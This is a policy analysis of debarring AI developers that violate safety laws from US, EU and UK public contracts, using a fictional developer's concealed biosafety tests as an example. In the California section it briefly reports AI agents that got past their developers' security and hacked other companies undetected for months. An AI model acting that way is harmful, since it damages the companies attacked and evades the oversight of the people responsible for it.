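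The researchers still thought that violations should count as a warning sign in responsibility decisions. They recommended training officers to interpret violations and requiring contractors to report those that had been "finally adjudicated" (Drabkin and Yukins, 2023, *AIRC Report on U.S. Labor Law Violations and Mandatory Debarment*).

Congress dropped a House proposal to bar the department from buying from recent violators of the National Labor Relations Act, told the center to publish its report and encouraged a conference. Lawmakers did say in their joint statement that an officer can already find a firm nonresponsible over a final ruling that it violated the act. That statement is not law, but it would help an officer who wanted to treat a final ruling on AI safety the same way.

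The study found that contracting officers often lacked the information and knowledge to weigh a labor violation, even though the Labor Department publishes a large database of violations. They would find it even harder to decide how much a skipped test for biological weapons risk should count.

### An AI safety rule and unproven allegations

Suppose the FAR Council required contracting officers to consider a developer's violations of AI safety laws, and Larkfield AI, the fictional developer in earlier examples, bid for a contract. The rule could easily avoid the due process problem by counting only final court rulings, because Larkfield would then have had its hearing before any officer considered its violations.

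Such a rule might apply to nobody. GAO found rulings against only 39 companies, while thousands of others had cases that mostly ended without a ruling, and those figures cover decades-old laws enforced by large agencies. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and a developer has good reason to settle without admitting liability.

The drafters could include settlements and formal findings by a regulator, as long as the officer tells Larkfield what the concern is, considers its reply and does not rely on the accusation alone. They should leave out subpoenas and complaints, because otherwise a state attorney general could threaten Larkfield's federal business just by filing a suit, as the labor board apparently did with contractors.

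An AI rule would be less open to the cost objection than either earlier rule, because it would apply to a handful of developers rather than tens of thousands of firms and would involve very few laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could advise contracting officers on the few cases that arose, unless Congress refused to fund the work.

An AI developer's safety lapses are also more closely connected to contract performance. A construction firm's overtime dispute may have nothing to do with the quality of its buildings, but Larkfield may sell the government the same model that it released to the public without a promised test. The council would have to rely on that reasoning, because it would have no study like the New York one to show that developers who break safety rules perform worse on contracts.

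### Compelled disclosure

Better drafting could fix most of this problem too. The rule could let Larkfield give the officer a copy of the court's ruling in confidence, without describing itself as a violator. The agency might not need to ask, because so few states have such laws that a federal official could collect the rulings directly. The agencies behind the 2016 rule hoped eventually to replace contractors' disclosures with better government databases, but the databases were not ready.

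A recent case suggests that courts may accept a narrow certification. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit lifted an injunction against President Trump's requirement that contractors certify they run no illegal diversity programs. The court reasoned in part that firms have no free speech right to violate discrimination law. A requirement to certify compliance with an AI safety law would be similar, although firms could still object if the law was too vague for them to know whether they had complied.

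### Presidential authority

Careful wording would help less here, because courts disagree about how much power Congress gave the president. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets a president set policies to make government purchasing "economical and efficient". In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld President Carter's wage and price standards for contractors because they were tied closely enough to those goals.

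Later courts have often been stricter. Between 2022 and early 2023, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against President Biden's 2021 order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the act concerns how efficiently the government buys, not how efficiently its contractors operate. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in April 2023 but vacated its decision after Biden withdrew the requirement.

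Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors did better in court. The Tenth Circuit sided with the government in April 2024 and the Fifth in February 2025, but a Ninth Circuit panel ruled against the wage order in November 2024. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Tenth Circuit case, and President Trump revoked the order in March 2025, so the disagreement among the courts was never settled.

An AI order would be least likely to be undone if it applied to the models that agencies buy. Requiring a developer to finish testing a model before an agency uses it is close to ordinary quality control. A rule meant to stop developers from endangering the public looks more like the vaccine order, because its main purpose lies outside procurement.

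Instead of the 1949 act, the FAR Council could rely on the 1984 statute that requires contractors to have a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics, as it did in 2000. No court ruled on that approach before the council revoked the 2000 rule. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what such phrases mean. They would probably accept that a developer that lied about its tests lacks integrity, but they might not conclude the same about a developer that missed a testing deadline in good faith.

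The argument from *Gould* would be weaker against an AI rule, because Congress has not set its own penalties for breaking a safety framework. It could become a serious objection if Congress passed an AI safety law with detailed penalties that did not include losing federal contracts.

### Late timing

If a rule reaches Congress in roughly the last 60 working days of a session, the next Congress can cancel it, however it is worded. In 2016 that period began in mid-June. The Fair Pay rule took almost 25 months to get from executive order to final text and missed the cutoff by about ten weeks. An administration that wants an AI safety rule should therefore begin in its first year.

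A rule issued early in a president's term would escape the Congressional Review Act, but a successor who opposed it could still revoke it. The Bush administration proposed and finished revoking the Clinton rule in less than nine months, and a president can revoke an executive order in a day.

But some rules issued late in a presidency last. The 2008 disclosure rule took effect in the final weeks of the Bush administration and survived under President Obama. The 2025 debarment revisions took effect three days before President Biden left office and have survived under President Trump. Congress had ordered the main part of the 2008 rule, and the debarment revisions were mostly technical. A rule on AI safety violations would have neither advantage unless Congress acted first.

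Until then, agencies can put safety requirements into individual contracts. A later administration could leave those terms out of new contracts, but developers that had already signed would remain bound unless an agency released them.

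## Writing exclusion into an AI safety statute

Congress could make exclusion an automatic penalty for breaking an AI safety law, as it has for some pollution and wage offenses. A later president could not revoke it, and nobody could object, as contractors did to the Obama labor rule, that the executive branch had invented it. Published accounts of the main federal AI bills of late 2026 mention no such penalty, and California's planned contractor reforms concern privacy and civil liberties, not safety. The best trigger would probably be a final court ruling that a developer knowingly or recklessly broke a legal safety duty, or lied about its safety work.

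### What changes when Congress sets the penalty

An official deciding whether to debar a firm under the FAR must judge whether it is trustworthy now, and may not debar it as punishment. In a statutory exclusion, Congress has already decided which conduct makes a firm ineligible, so the official mainly has to confirm that the conduct occurred. If the firm has since reformed, that usually makes no difference. The Congressional Research Service notes that lawyers sometimes call these exclusions "inducement debarments" because they give firms another reason to obey the underlying law.

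Of the 17 statutes on the service's 2015 list, 12 require exclusion and five leave the decision to an official. Only five of the 17 depend on a conviction, and only four provide for a waiver. Even the mandatory statutes may leave agencies some discretion, since an agency could argue that it can choose whom to exclude just as a prosecutor can choose whom to charge.

Eight of the 17 penalize false claims, such as putting a "Made in America" label on a foreign product, posing as a small business, or wrongly certifying that a firm does no business in Sudan. A developer that lied about its safety tests would fit this pattern well. The Walsh-Healey Act also provides a precedent for safety itself, because a supplier can lose its eligibility under the Act for maintaining hazardous working conditions.

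Congress has to be careful not to make the exclusion too openly punitive. If a court decided that it was in effect a criminal penalty, the government could not impose it after an ordinary civil case or apply it to conduct from before the law passed. A clause that named a particular company could also violate the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish someone without a trial. The safest course is to call the exclusion a civil sanction, apply it to every developer and cover only future conduct.

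### The pollution and wage laws

The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act exclude only the facility where a convicted company broke the law, and the exclusion lasts until the head of the EPA certifies that the company has corrected the problem. This gives the company a strong reason to fix the facility, but a company that fixes it quickly may lose very little business.

Excluding a single facility makes sense for pollution because a leaking tank is in one place. A frontier model can run in dozens of data centers at once, and the fault usually lies in how the developer trained, tested or released it. The nearest equivalent to a facility would be all the models that go through the same release process.

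The Davis-Bacon Act and the Service Contract Act set minimum pay on federal construction and service contracts. The Labor Department decides whether a contractor underpaid its workers, and the contractor can ask for a hearing. A violator is barred from federal contracts for three years, as are other companies in which it has an interest. The fixed term makes the end date predictable, but under Davis-Bacon a contractor that repays its workers at once is excluded for as long as one that never does.

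| | Clean Air and Clean Water Acts | Davis-Bacon Act | Service Contract Act | FAR debarment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conviction for certain crimes | Failure to pay required wages | Failure to pay required compensation | A listed cause and a lack of present responsibility |
| Who decides | A court convicts, and the EPA decides when the exclusion ends | Secretary of Labor | Secretary of Labor | Suspending and debarring official |
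| Scope | All agencies, but one facility | All agencies | All agencies | All executive branch agencies |
| Length | Until the EPA certifies correction | Three years | Three years | Generally no more than three years |
| Waiver | The president, in the country's paramount interest, with notice to Congress | None in the statute | Secretary of Labor, in unusual circumstances | An agency head, for a compelling reason |
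| How a later administration could weaken it | Prosecute fewer companies | Investigate fewer contractors | Investigate fewer contractors or grant waivers | Exclude fewer firms or change the FAR |

These laws have lasted far longer than the Clinton and Obama rules. Congress added exclusion to Davis-Bacon in 1935 and passed the Service Contract Act in 1965. The two pollution provisions date from 1970 and 1972. All four have remained law under presidents of both parties, although a president can suspend all of Davis-Bacon in a national emergency. George W. Bush did so in the areas hit by Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and lifted the suspension within about two months.

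A statute can remain in force without anyone using it. If the Justice Department stops prosecuting water pollution, the Clean Water Act will exclude nobody from federal contracts. An AI safety law would have the same weakness if only a federal official could start the exclusion process.

### The federal AI bills of late 2026

Three bills would regulate frontier AI, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would control developers:

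- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
- **The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require federal approval before a developer released an advanced model.
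- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would rely on independent organizations to check developers and would set no binding federal safety standards.

The comparison does not mention exclusion from federal contracts. Neither does the SAFE AI Act sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), in which Jacobs names civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with bipartisan sponsors, had harsher penalties. According to a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, a developer that violated an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and the bill also included prison terms of up to 10 years. Trahan has since revised that bill.

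A summary can leave out a minor provision, so congressional staff should check the full texts before they add an exclusion clause. The SAFE AI Act is the easiest place to add one because its sponsors are still asking for comments. Representative Don Beyer said they want feedback from experts and safety leaders.

Even without such a clause, any of these bills could make debarment under the FAR easier. Defying an emergency order would probably be an offense that shows a lack of business integrity, and a conviction for such an offense is already a listed cause for debarment. A federal civil penalty could also count if the court found dishonesty. Officials would then rely less on the catch-all cause.

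Exclusion can be useful even if the government has the power to keep dangerous models off the market, because blocking a model does little about a developer that lied to get its model approved. The regulator could fine that developer, but the largest fine in the July bill equals less than two hours of OpenAI's sales.

Other proposals also stop short of exclusion. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would make defense contractors disclose known risks and serious incidents. Under the proposal, companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems' safety could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm. These standards of fault would work well in an exclusion clause because they don't cover honest mistakes.

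### California's contractor reforms

California has gone further than Congress in connecting AI policy to public contracts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) on March 30, about a month after the Defense Department began its action against Anthropic. The order gave state agencies until July 28 to recommend changes to the rules on contractor responsibility, suspension and ineligibility. The changes are meant to keep the state from contracting with firms "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties".

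The phrase "judicially determined" protects firms from losing business over an accusation, since a complaint, a subpoena or a regulator's opinion would not be enough. The order's examples are limited to free speech, voting, discrimination and surveillance, so it would not cover a ruling that a developer ignored its own bioweapons tests. If California won its public nuisance claim against OpenAI, that would probably not count either.

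The same order told agencies to recommend new certifications, in which firms bidding for state work would explain how they prevent misuse of their technology. The listed concerns include child sexual abuse material, harmful bias and civil rights violations, but the list is not exhaustive, so the state could add safety testing. *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement*, a memo for the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (Robledo, Yelovich and colleagues, 2026), warned that the bias certification might conflict with President Trump's December 2025 order on AI, which called for "minimally burdensome" regulation and tied some federal funding to states' compliance.

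Newsom also told the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal supply chain risk designation. If the officer finds a designation improper, the state must issue guidance so that its departments can still buy easily from the company. The order does not specify whether "new" includes the designations Anthropic had received earlier that month. A state can already ignore a federal designation when it spends its own money, so the guidance would mainly reassure cautious purchasing staff. It would not let a department use federal grant money to buy from a debarred developer, because the federal grant rules would still apply.

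It is unclear whether agencies delivered their July recommendations or whether Newsom accepted them. His next AI order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), mentions the March order in its preamble but not the outcome of the recommendations. A firm bidding for state work should ask the Department of General Services which rules now apply.

The September order dealt with safety regulation instead. It called for recommendations by November 16 on placing independent auditors inside AI labs, verifying developers' safety frameworks, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making developers report more kinds of loss-of-control incidents. The order followed reports of AI agents that had got past their developers' security and hacked other companies, some of them undetected for months.

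On November 18, California published a report recommending that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The governor's announcement does not mention public contracts.

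Those standards would still help an official who wanted to exclude a developer. A court would apply the same test to every developer, so none could avoid a judgment by promising less in its own framework. But the legislature would have to pass the standards first, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor could revoke both executive orders.

### Conviction, judgment or regulator's finding

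A conviction is the hardest trigger to challenge, because the government must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt and the developer has every protection of a criminal trial. But prosecutors can bring a case only if Congress makes the conduct a crime, and they may prefer to settle with a large company. If only federal crimes counted, an attorney general could protect a developer from exclusion by never charging it.

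A regulator can act much sooner than a jury and may understand the evidence better. The wage laws show that this can be done fairly, because they let contractors get a hearing before losing their eligibility. The danger is that the regulator could come under political control. The Defense Department's case against Anthropic rested on a technical claim that it later dropped, and an agency head who wanted to punish the company could have made a "finding" just as easily. A vague trigger for exclusion would add to the risk. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, reviewers pointed out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. The term "critical safety incident" could cause the same problem.

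Civil judgments are a reasonable compromise. A judge who does not work for the administration decides whether the developer broke the law, and the government only has to show that this is more likely than not. State attorneys general can bring cases too, so the rule would still work if federal enforcement stopped. The main drawbacks are that a developer could appeal for years or pay to settle the case before the court reached a decision.

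On balance, Congress should make either a final civil judgment or a conviction the trigger for exclusion. A regulator's finding should remain evidence for the suspending and debarring official. The FAR already lets that official suspend a firm at once if the danger is urgent, so the statute does not need to provide a fast route of its own.

### A model clause

The clause below assumes that Congress attaches it to a law with clear safety duties.

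1. A developer becomes ineligible when a federal or state court finally rules, in a civil or criminal case, that it knowingly or recklessly broke a safety duty in this act or a similar state law, or made a materially false statement about its safety work. The conduct must have occurred after this act took effect.
2. The exclusion begins 30 days after the ruling becomes final. The General Services Administration must enter it in SAM.gov, and no official may decide against it.
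3. Agencies may not acquire the developer's AI models, or products that depend on them, through any contract, grant, other agreement or reseller. They may keep using a model already in service for nine months but may not accept a new one.
4. The exclusion lasts at least one year. After that, it continues until the Center for AI Standards and Innovation certifies that the developer has corrected the failure. If the center does not answer a request within 60 days, the developer may ask a federal court to decide.
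5. If a developer settles such a case after a judge has allowed it to proceed, the developer must accept three years of independent monitoring. If it refuses, it is excluded for one year.
6. Only the president may waive the exclusion, for one named use and for up to six months at a time, after explaining to Congress why no other supplier can do the work.

The clause takes its condition for ending the exclusion from the pollution laws and its fixed minimum period from the wage laws. The minimum keeps a developer from replacing a few managers and returning within weeks, and the condition gives it a reason to repair its testing before the exclusion ends.

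The third paragraph is broader than most exclusion statutes. The Congressional Research Service notes that statutory exclusions generally lack the FAR's express bans on subcontracts, new work and options. If Congress wrote only that agencies may not "award contracts" to the developer, agencies might still get its models through cloud providers or "other transaction" agreements. The paragraph does not cover products unrelated to AI, so a ruling against Google would not stop agencies from buying its ordinary data storage.

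The 60-day limit addresses a problem the Institute for Security and Technology found in the framework it reviewed, which let a developer release its model if federal evaluators missed their deadline. Automatic approval would reward a developer for overwhelming a small agency with documents, but without a deadline, a reformed developer could stay excluded because the agency was short of staff. Letting a court decide avoids both problems.

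Congress should also avoid defining "developer" by computing power alone. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold. The clause could also cover any general-purpose model that the center finds to be as capable as models above the threshold.

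### How the clause would work in practice

Larkfield AI, the fictional developer in earlier examples, sent an agency reports of two tests it never ran. If a court found that its managers knew, Larkfield would be excluded regardless of any later reforms. The scoring bug that hid its model's ability to help make a biological weapon would not trigger the clause, because an honest error is neither knowing nor reckless. The clause would apply if Larkfield found the bug and then assured customers that the model was safe.

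The wording would also matter in California's case against OpenAI, if the clause had been law when the events occurred. Winning under the Unfair Competition Law alone would not trigger an exclusion, so the attorney general would have to ask the court to find specifically that the company knew its statements were false or recklessly ignored the truth.

A court might take three years to reach a final ruling, and by then agencies would probably have stopped using the model. This delay is a serious limitation if the aim is to protect agencies from that model. It matters less if the aim is to make executives more careful about releases, since they would know that no later official could quietly waive the exclusion.

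A drawback of automatic exclusion is that it gives firms less reason to settle, according to the 2022 labor study, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake could afford to fight every case. The settlement paragraph reduces this problem by allowing monitoring instead of exclusion. Because that option might encourage attorneys general to sue over weak claims in the hope of imposing a monitor, it applies only after a judge has let the case proceed.

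## Exclusion grounds in EU and UK procurement law

An AI developer that broke a voluntary safety promise would be easier to exclude under EU or UK law than under the FAR, but the exclusion would usually apply to fewer public buyers. Both systems let a buyer reject a bidder for professional misconduct, a ground broader than any specific cause on the US list. In the EU, each buyer generally decides for itself whether to exclude a bidder. The UK has had a central debarment list since February 2025, but it was still empty in August 2026.

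### Mandatory and discretionary grounds

Directive 2014/24 governs most large public purchases in the EU through the national laws that implement it. Article 57 sets the grounds for excluding a bidder. A buyer must exclude a firm if the firm or someone who runs it has a final conviction for an offense such as corruption, fraud, money laundering, terrorism or human trafficking. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells also identifies a hybrid group of grounds. Unpaid taxes, for example, require exclusion only after a final ruling.

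The remaining grounds are discretionary unless a member state makes them compulsory. A buyer may exclude a firm for "grave professional misconduct", for serious failures under an earlier public contract, or for misleading the buyer during the procurement. A buyer may also exclude a firm for breaching environmental, social or labor law. This ground does not cover AI safety law, so a buyer would normally have to treat a safety lapse as professional misconduct.

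### What counts as grave professional misconduct

The leading case is *Forposta* (2012), decided by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. It concerned a Polish law that made buyers exclude any firm that had lost an earlier contract with them through its own fault, if at least 5% of the contract's value remained unperformed. The Court held that professional misconduct covers all wrongful conduct that affects a firm's professional credibility. Misconduct is normally "grave" only if it shows wrongful intent or fairly serious negligence, and poor performance alone does not prove either. The automatic rule was unlawful because buyers must assess each firm individually.

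The Court has applied this definition to firms fined by regulators. In *Generali* (2014), a Hungarian agency excluded an insurer whose agreements with car dealers broke competition law. Mondaq's *Generali-Providencia Biztosító Zrt v Közbeszerzési Hatóság* reports that the Court again defined misconduct by its effect on professional credibility. Blake Morgan's *ECJ provides guidance on the grave professional misconduct discretionary exclusion* describes a similar Italian case, in which the Court held that a competition breach, particularly one that led to a fine, was grave professional misconduct, but that the buyer still had to assess the firm's circumstances before excluding it.

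Under *Article 57 Exclusion grounds*, a buyer can demonstrate misconduct "by appropriate means", which could include a developer's own test logs, without waiting for a fine. The misconduct also does not have to make the product worse. According to the directive's preamble, which the Court of Justice of the EU quotes in *Generali*, misconduct can make a firm unsuitable even if it has the technical and economic capacity to do the work. A US contracting officer, by contrast, has to connect a lapse to the contract in question.

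Exclusion must also be proportionate. According to the preamble, minor irregularities should lead to exclusion only in exceptional circumstances, although repeated ones can justify it. A buyer that excluded a developer over one late test report would probably lose in court.

### Failures under an earlier contract

A buyer can exclude a firm that seriously or persistently failed to meet a substantive requirement of an earlier public contract, if the failure led to early termination, damages or a comparable sanction. In *Meca Srl v Comune di Napoli* (2019), Naples had ended a school catering contract after an outbreak of food poisoning. The caterer sued over the termination and bid for the next contract. Under Italian law, the lawsuit prevented the city from excluding the caterer because of the termination. The Court of Justice held that a lawsuit could not stop a buyer from judging a firm's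 reliability. An AI developer therefore could not protect its eligibility just by disputing a termination in court.

In *Delta Antrepriză* (2019), a Romanian builder's group had used a subcontractor without a municipality's permission. The municipality ended the contract and reported the termination on an online procurement platform (McLean, 2019, *ECJ guidance on applying exclusions to potential problem bidders*). Another buyer then excluded the builder from a road project. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted that unauthorized subcontracting could justify exclusion if it broke the relationship of trust, but the second buyer had to make its own assessment and let the builder show what it had changed. The same argument for exclusion could apply to a reseller that secretly replaced an agency's tested model with an untested one.

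### Time limits and self-cleaning

Unless a final judgment sets a different period, a discretionary exclusion can last up to three years from the relevant event, and a mandatory one up to five years from the conviction. In *Vossloh Laeis* (2018), the Court counted the three years for a cartel from the competition authority's decision. A buyer might argue that the period for an AI offense should likewise run from a regulator's decision, though the case concerned only cartels.

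A firm can regain its eligibility sooner through "self-cleaning". It must show that it has paid or agreed to pay compensation for any harm, actively helped investigators establish the facts, and made technical, organizational and staff changes to prevent a repeat. If the evidence is sufficient, the buyer must not exclude the firm. EU Law Live's *Court of Justice clarifies scope and effects of self-cleaning clause* notes that the 2014 directive introduced this opportunity.

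In *RTS infra* (2021), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that firms can rely on their right to present evidence of reform even if national law omits that right. Buyers can expect firms to include this evidence with their bids only if the law or the tender documents require it.

The questions resemble those a US official asks about present responsibility, but a purchasing manager in a small town may have to answer them. Few such buyers could tell whether an AI developer's new testing program works, so they would do better to ask for an independent evaluator's report than to judge the test logs themselves.

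### A breach of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them and inform the companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models, which the act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

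The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that enforcement would begin on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay these powers.

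A developer with €40 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of €1.2 billion, but the act does not bar offenders from public contracts, so a buyer would have to rely on Article 57. A fine would help the buyer's case, because the Commission can impose one only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but ordinary negligence might not be "grave". A fine for a missing document should rarely lead to exclusion, while a fine for knowingly releasing a dangerous model without the required evaluation usually could. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that developers can also be fined for giving the AI Office misleading information. Such a fine would be particularly useful evidence, because it bears directly on integrity.

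If the developer appealed, a national buyer could cite *Meca* and make its own assessment while the appeal was pending. The EU's own institutions, however, need a final judgment or final administrative decision showing wrongful intent or gross negligence, according to the EESC's *Non-exclusion Document*, though an EU panel can recommend exclusion earlier, based on established facts.

### A breach of the Code of Practice

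The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework, evaluate their models and report the results to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A developer that breaks the code has not necessarily broken the act, because it can comply with the act in other ways. But it may still have committed professional misconduct. If executives secretly skipped an evaluation the code required and kept advertising the company as a signatory, they misled customers about its safety work. A buyer could then reasonably doubt the company's integrity without waiting for the AI Office to act.

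If the developer withdrew from the code openly, the case for exclusion would be weak. The directive requires equal treatment of bidders, and the buyer would struggle to explain why a former signatory was less trustworthy than a company that never signed.

### The proposed EU Public Procurement Act

On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the 2014 directives with one regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU legislation, reproduces the announcement in *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026). Ministers debated the proposal on December 3, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026), but they and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text.

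The target for ending negotiations is the last quarter of 2027, according to a timetable from ANCE (2026), the Italian builders' association. The regulation would apply two years after entering into force (Loyens & Loeff, *From three Directives to one Regulation*), so Article 57 will probably remain the law until at least late 2029.

The proposed EU Public Procurement Act would make buyers consider security risks from planning through to the end of a contract. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* lists cyberattacks, espionage, foreign interference and overreliance on suppliers outside the EU among these risks. If one materialized, a buyer could exclude a bidder or end a contract. Buyers could use these powers against a developer that left its model's weights exposed, but the powers could also count against a careful developer because it is American.

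*EU public-procurement revamp targets origin, green requirements in draft law* (Pandiello, 2026) reported in July that an early draft of the EU's new procurement law would expand the grounds for exclusion. A leaked draft of the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* kept seven mandatory grounds for serious crimes and added convictions for illegal deforestation. It moved breaches of rules on waste shipments, product design and pay transparency into an existing optional ground. Lawmakers could also name serious AI Act breaches in that ground, so that buyers would not have to argue over whether such breaches count as misconduct.

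A separate cybersecurity proposal would add grounds for excluding high-risk technology suppliers, according to the Austrian Ministry of Justice's list of pending EU laws. Such an exclusion would be closer to a US supply chain risk designation than to debarment for misconduct.

### The grounds in the UK's Procurement Act

The UK replaced its version of the EU rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on February 24, 2025. The act covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while Scotland keeps its own rules. Schedule 6 lists mandatory grounds for exclusion, including fraud, bribery, tax offenses and corporate manslaughter. A developer convicted of corporate manslaughter after an AI accident would face mandatory exclusion, but prosecutors would first have to prove that gross management failures caused a death.

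Schedule 7 lists discretionary grounds, including professional misconduct, serious breach of a public contract and persistent poor performance. Misconduct includes dishonesty, impropriety or a serious breach of ethical or professional standards that apply to the supplier, whether or not those standards are mandatory. The FAR has no provision as useful to an official dealing with a voluntary safety promise.

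A developer could argue that its safety framework is company policy, not a professional standard. That defense would be weaker if the developer had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

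To exclude a supplier, the buyer must find that the ground applies and, after considering the supplier's evidence of reform, conclude that the circumstances behind it are continuing or likely to recur. As in the United States, a past lapse matters mainly as evidence of future risk.

### The debarment list

A UK buyer that excludes a supplier on certain grounds must notify the government within 30 days, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Procurement Act 2023*. A minister can then investigate and add the supplier to a public list. The investigators work in the UK Government's *Debarment Review Service*, which joined the new Government Commercial Agency in April 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Changes to the UK Procurement Regime in 2025* notes that ministers can list foreign suppliers, so an American developer could be listed.

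The UK Government's *Debarment List* states that buyers must exclude a supplier listed on a mandatory ground but may choose whether to exclude one listed on a discretionary ground. A developer listed for professional misconduct, a discretionary ground, could therefore keep winning contracts from buyers that accepted its explanation. Ashurst's *Procurement Act 2023* gives the maximum period for a listing as five years.

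Before the listing takes effect, the supplier has eight working days to ask a court to suspend it. The supplier can also appeal within 30 days, but only by arguing that the minister made a material mistake of law. In national security cases, the court may hear sensitive evidence without the supplier present. The UK Government's *Debarment* guidance says this is expected to happen only in very limited circumstances. A listed supplier can later ask the minister to take it off the list if its circumstances have changed.

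### The Grenfell Tower investigations

The UK government wanted to use the new powers early, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Procurement Act 2023* (2025). In February 2025, a minister told Parliament that the government would investigate whether seven organizations had committed professional misconduct. A public inquiry had criticized them over the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in a London apartment block. They included the cladding maker Arconic, the insulation firm Kingspan and the main contractor, Rydon.

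The government paused the investigations on July 10, 2025. Fox (2025) reported in *Grenfell investigation into banning firms, paused* that police and prosecutors had requested the pause to protect their criminal investigation, and that charging decisions were expected by the end of 2026. The ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Grenfell Tower* (2025) says that the debarment investigations had reached no conclusion and that individual buyers could still exclude the firms. The Ministry of Defence (2026) confirmed in an August 2026 reply to a freedom of information request that nobody had yet been added to the list.

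The UK act has no equivalent of a US suspension, which can keep a firm out of government contracts while prosecutors work on a case. An AI accident that killed people could produce the same result as the Grenfell fire. A more serious accident would be more likely to lead to a criminal investigation, and prosecutors might ask ministers to wait years before deciding whether to exclude the developer.

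### One lapse under three systems

Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional developer in earlier examples, has signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments. Its framework promises an outside test for biological weapons risk before every release. The chief executive orders staff by email to release a model without the test and to hide the omission from customers. A journalist obtains the emails. No contract required the test, no regulator has acted and nobody has been hurt.

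| | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | The catch-all, which is open to challenge | Grave professional misconduct | Professional misconduct |
| Proof | More likely than not, plus a lack of present responsibility | "Appropriate means" and an individual assessment | Evidence of misconduct that is continuing or likely to recur |
| Who decides | One agency's suspending and debarring official | Each public buyer | Each public buyer, or a minister for the central list |
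| Reach | New contracts and grants across the executive branch | Usually one procurement | One procurement, or a listing that lets every buyer exclude the firm |
| Length | Generally up to three years | Up to three years from the event | Up to five years on the list |
| Route back | Proof of reform, or an administrative agreement | Self-cleaning, shown to each buyer | Self-cleaning, removal from the list or an appeal |

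The emails would probably be enough for a European buyer to exclude Larkfield, because they show deliberate concealment by the person who runs the company. A US official would have a weaker legal case, but a debarment would exclude Larkfield from contracts across the executive branch. In Europe, a French ministry could lawfully exclude Larkfield in the same week that a Dutch one lawfully hired it, provided each had assessed the evidence properly.

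UK buyers also have more power over existing contracts than US buyers. A discretionary ground that arises after the award can allow a UK buyer to terminate the contract, even if the supplier is not on the debarment list, whereas a US debarment normally lets current contracts continue. EU and UK buyers can also check subcontractors and require the supplier to replace them, so Larkfield could not count on selling to these buyers through a cloud provider.

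If the AI Office later fined Larkfield, European buyers would no longer have to rely on leaked emails. The fine would matter less in the US, where an official could treat it as evidence but not as a civil judgment, because no court had issued it.

Suppose Larkfield then replaced its chief executive and let an outside laboratory approve every release. In the United States it would have to persuade one official, who could restore its eligibility everywhere. In the EU it would have a right to return once its evidence was sufficient, but it might have to prove its case again in every tender until the three years ended.
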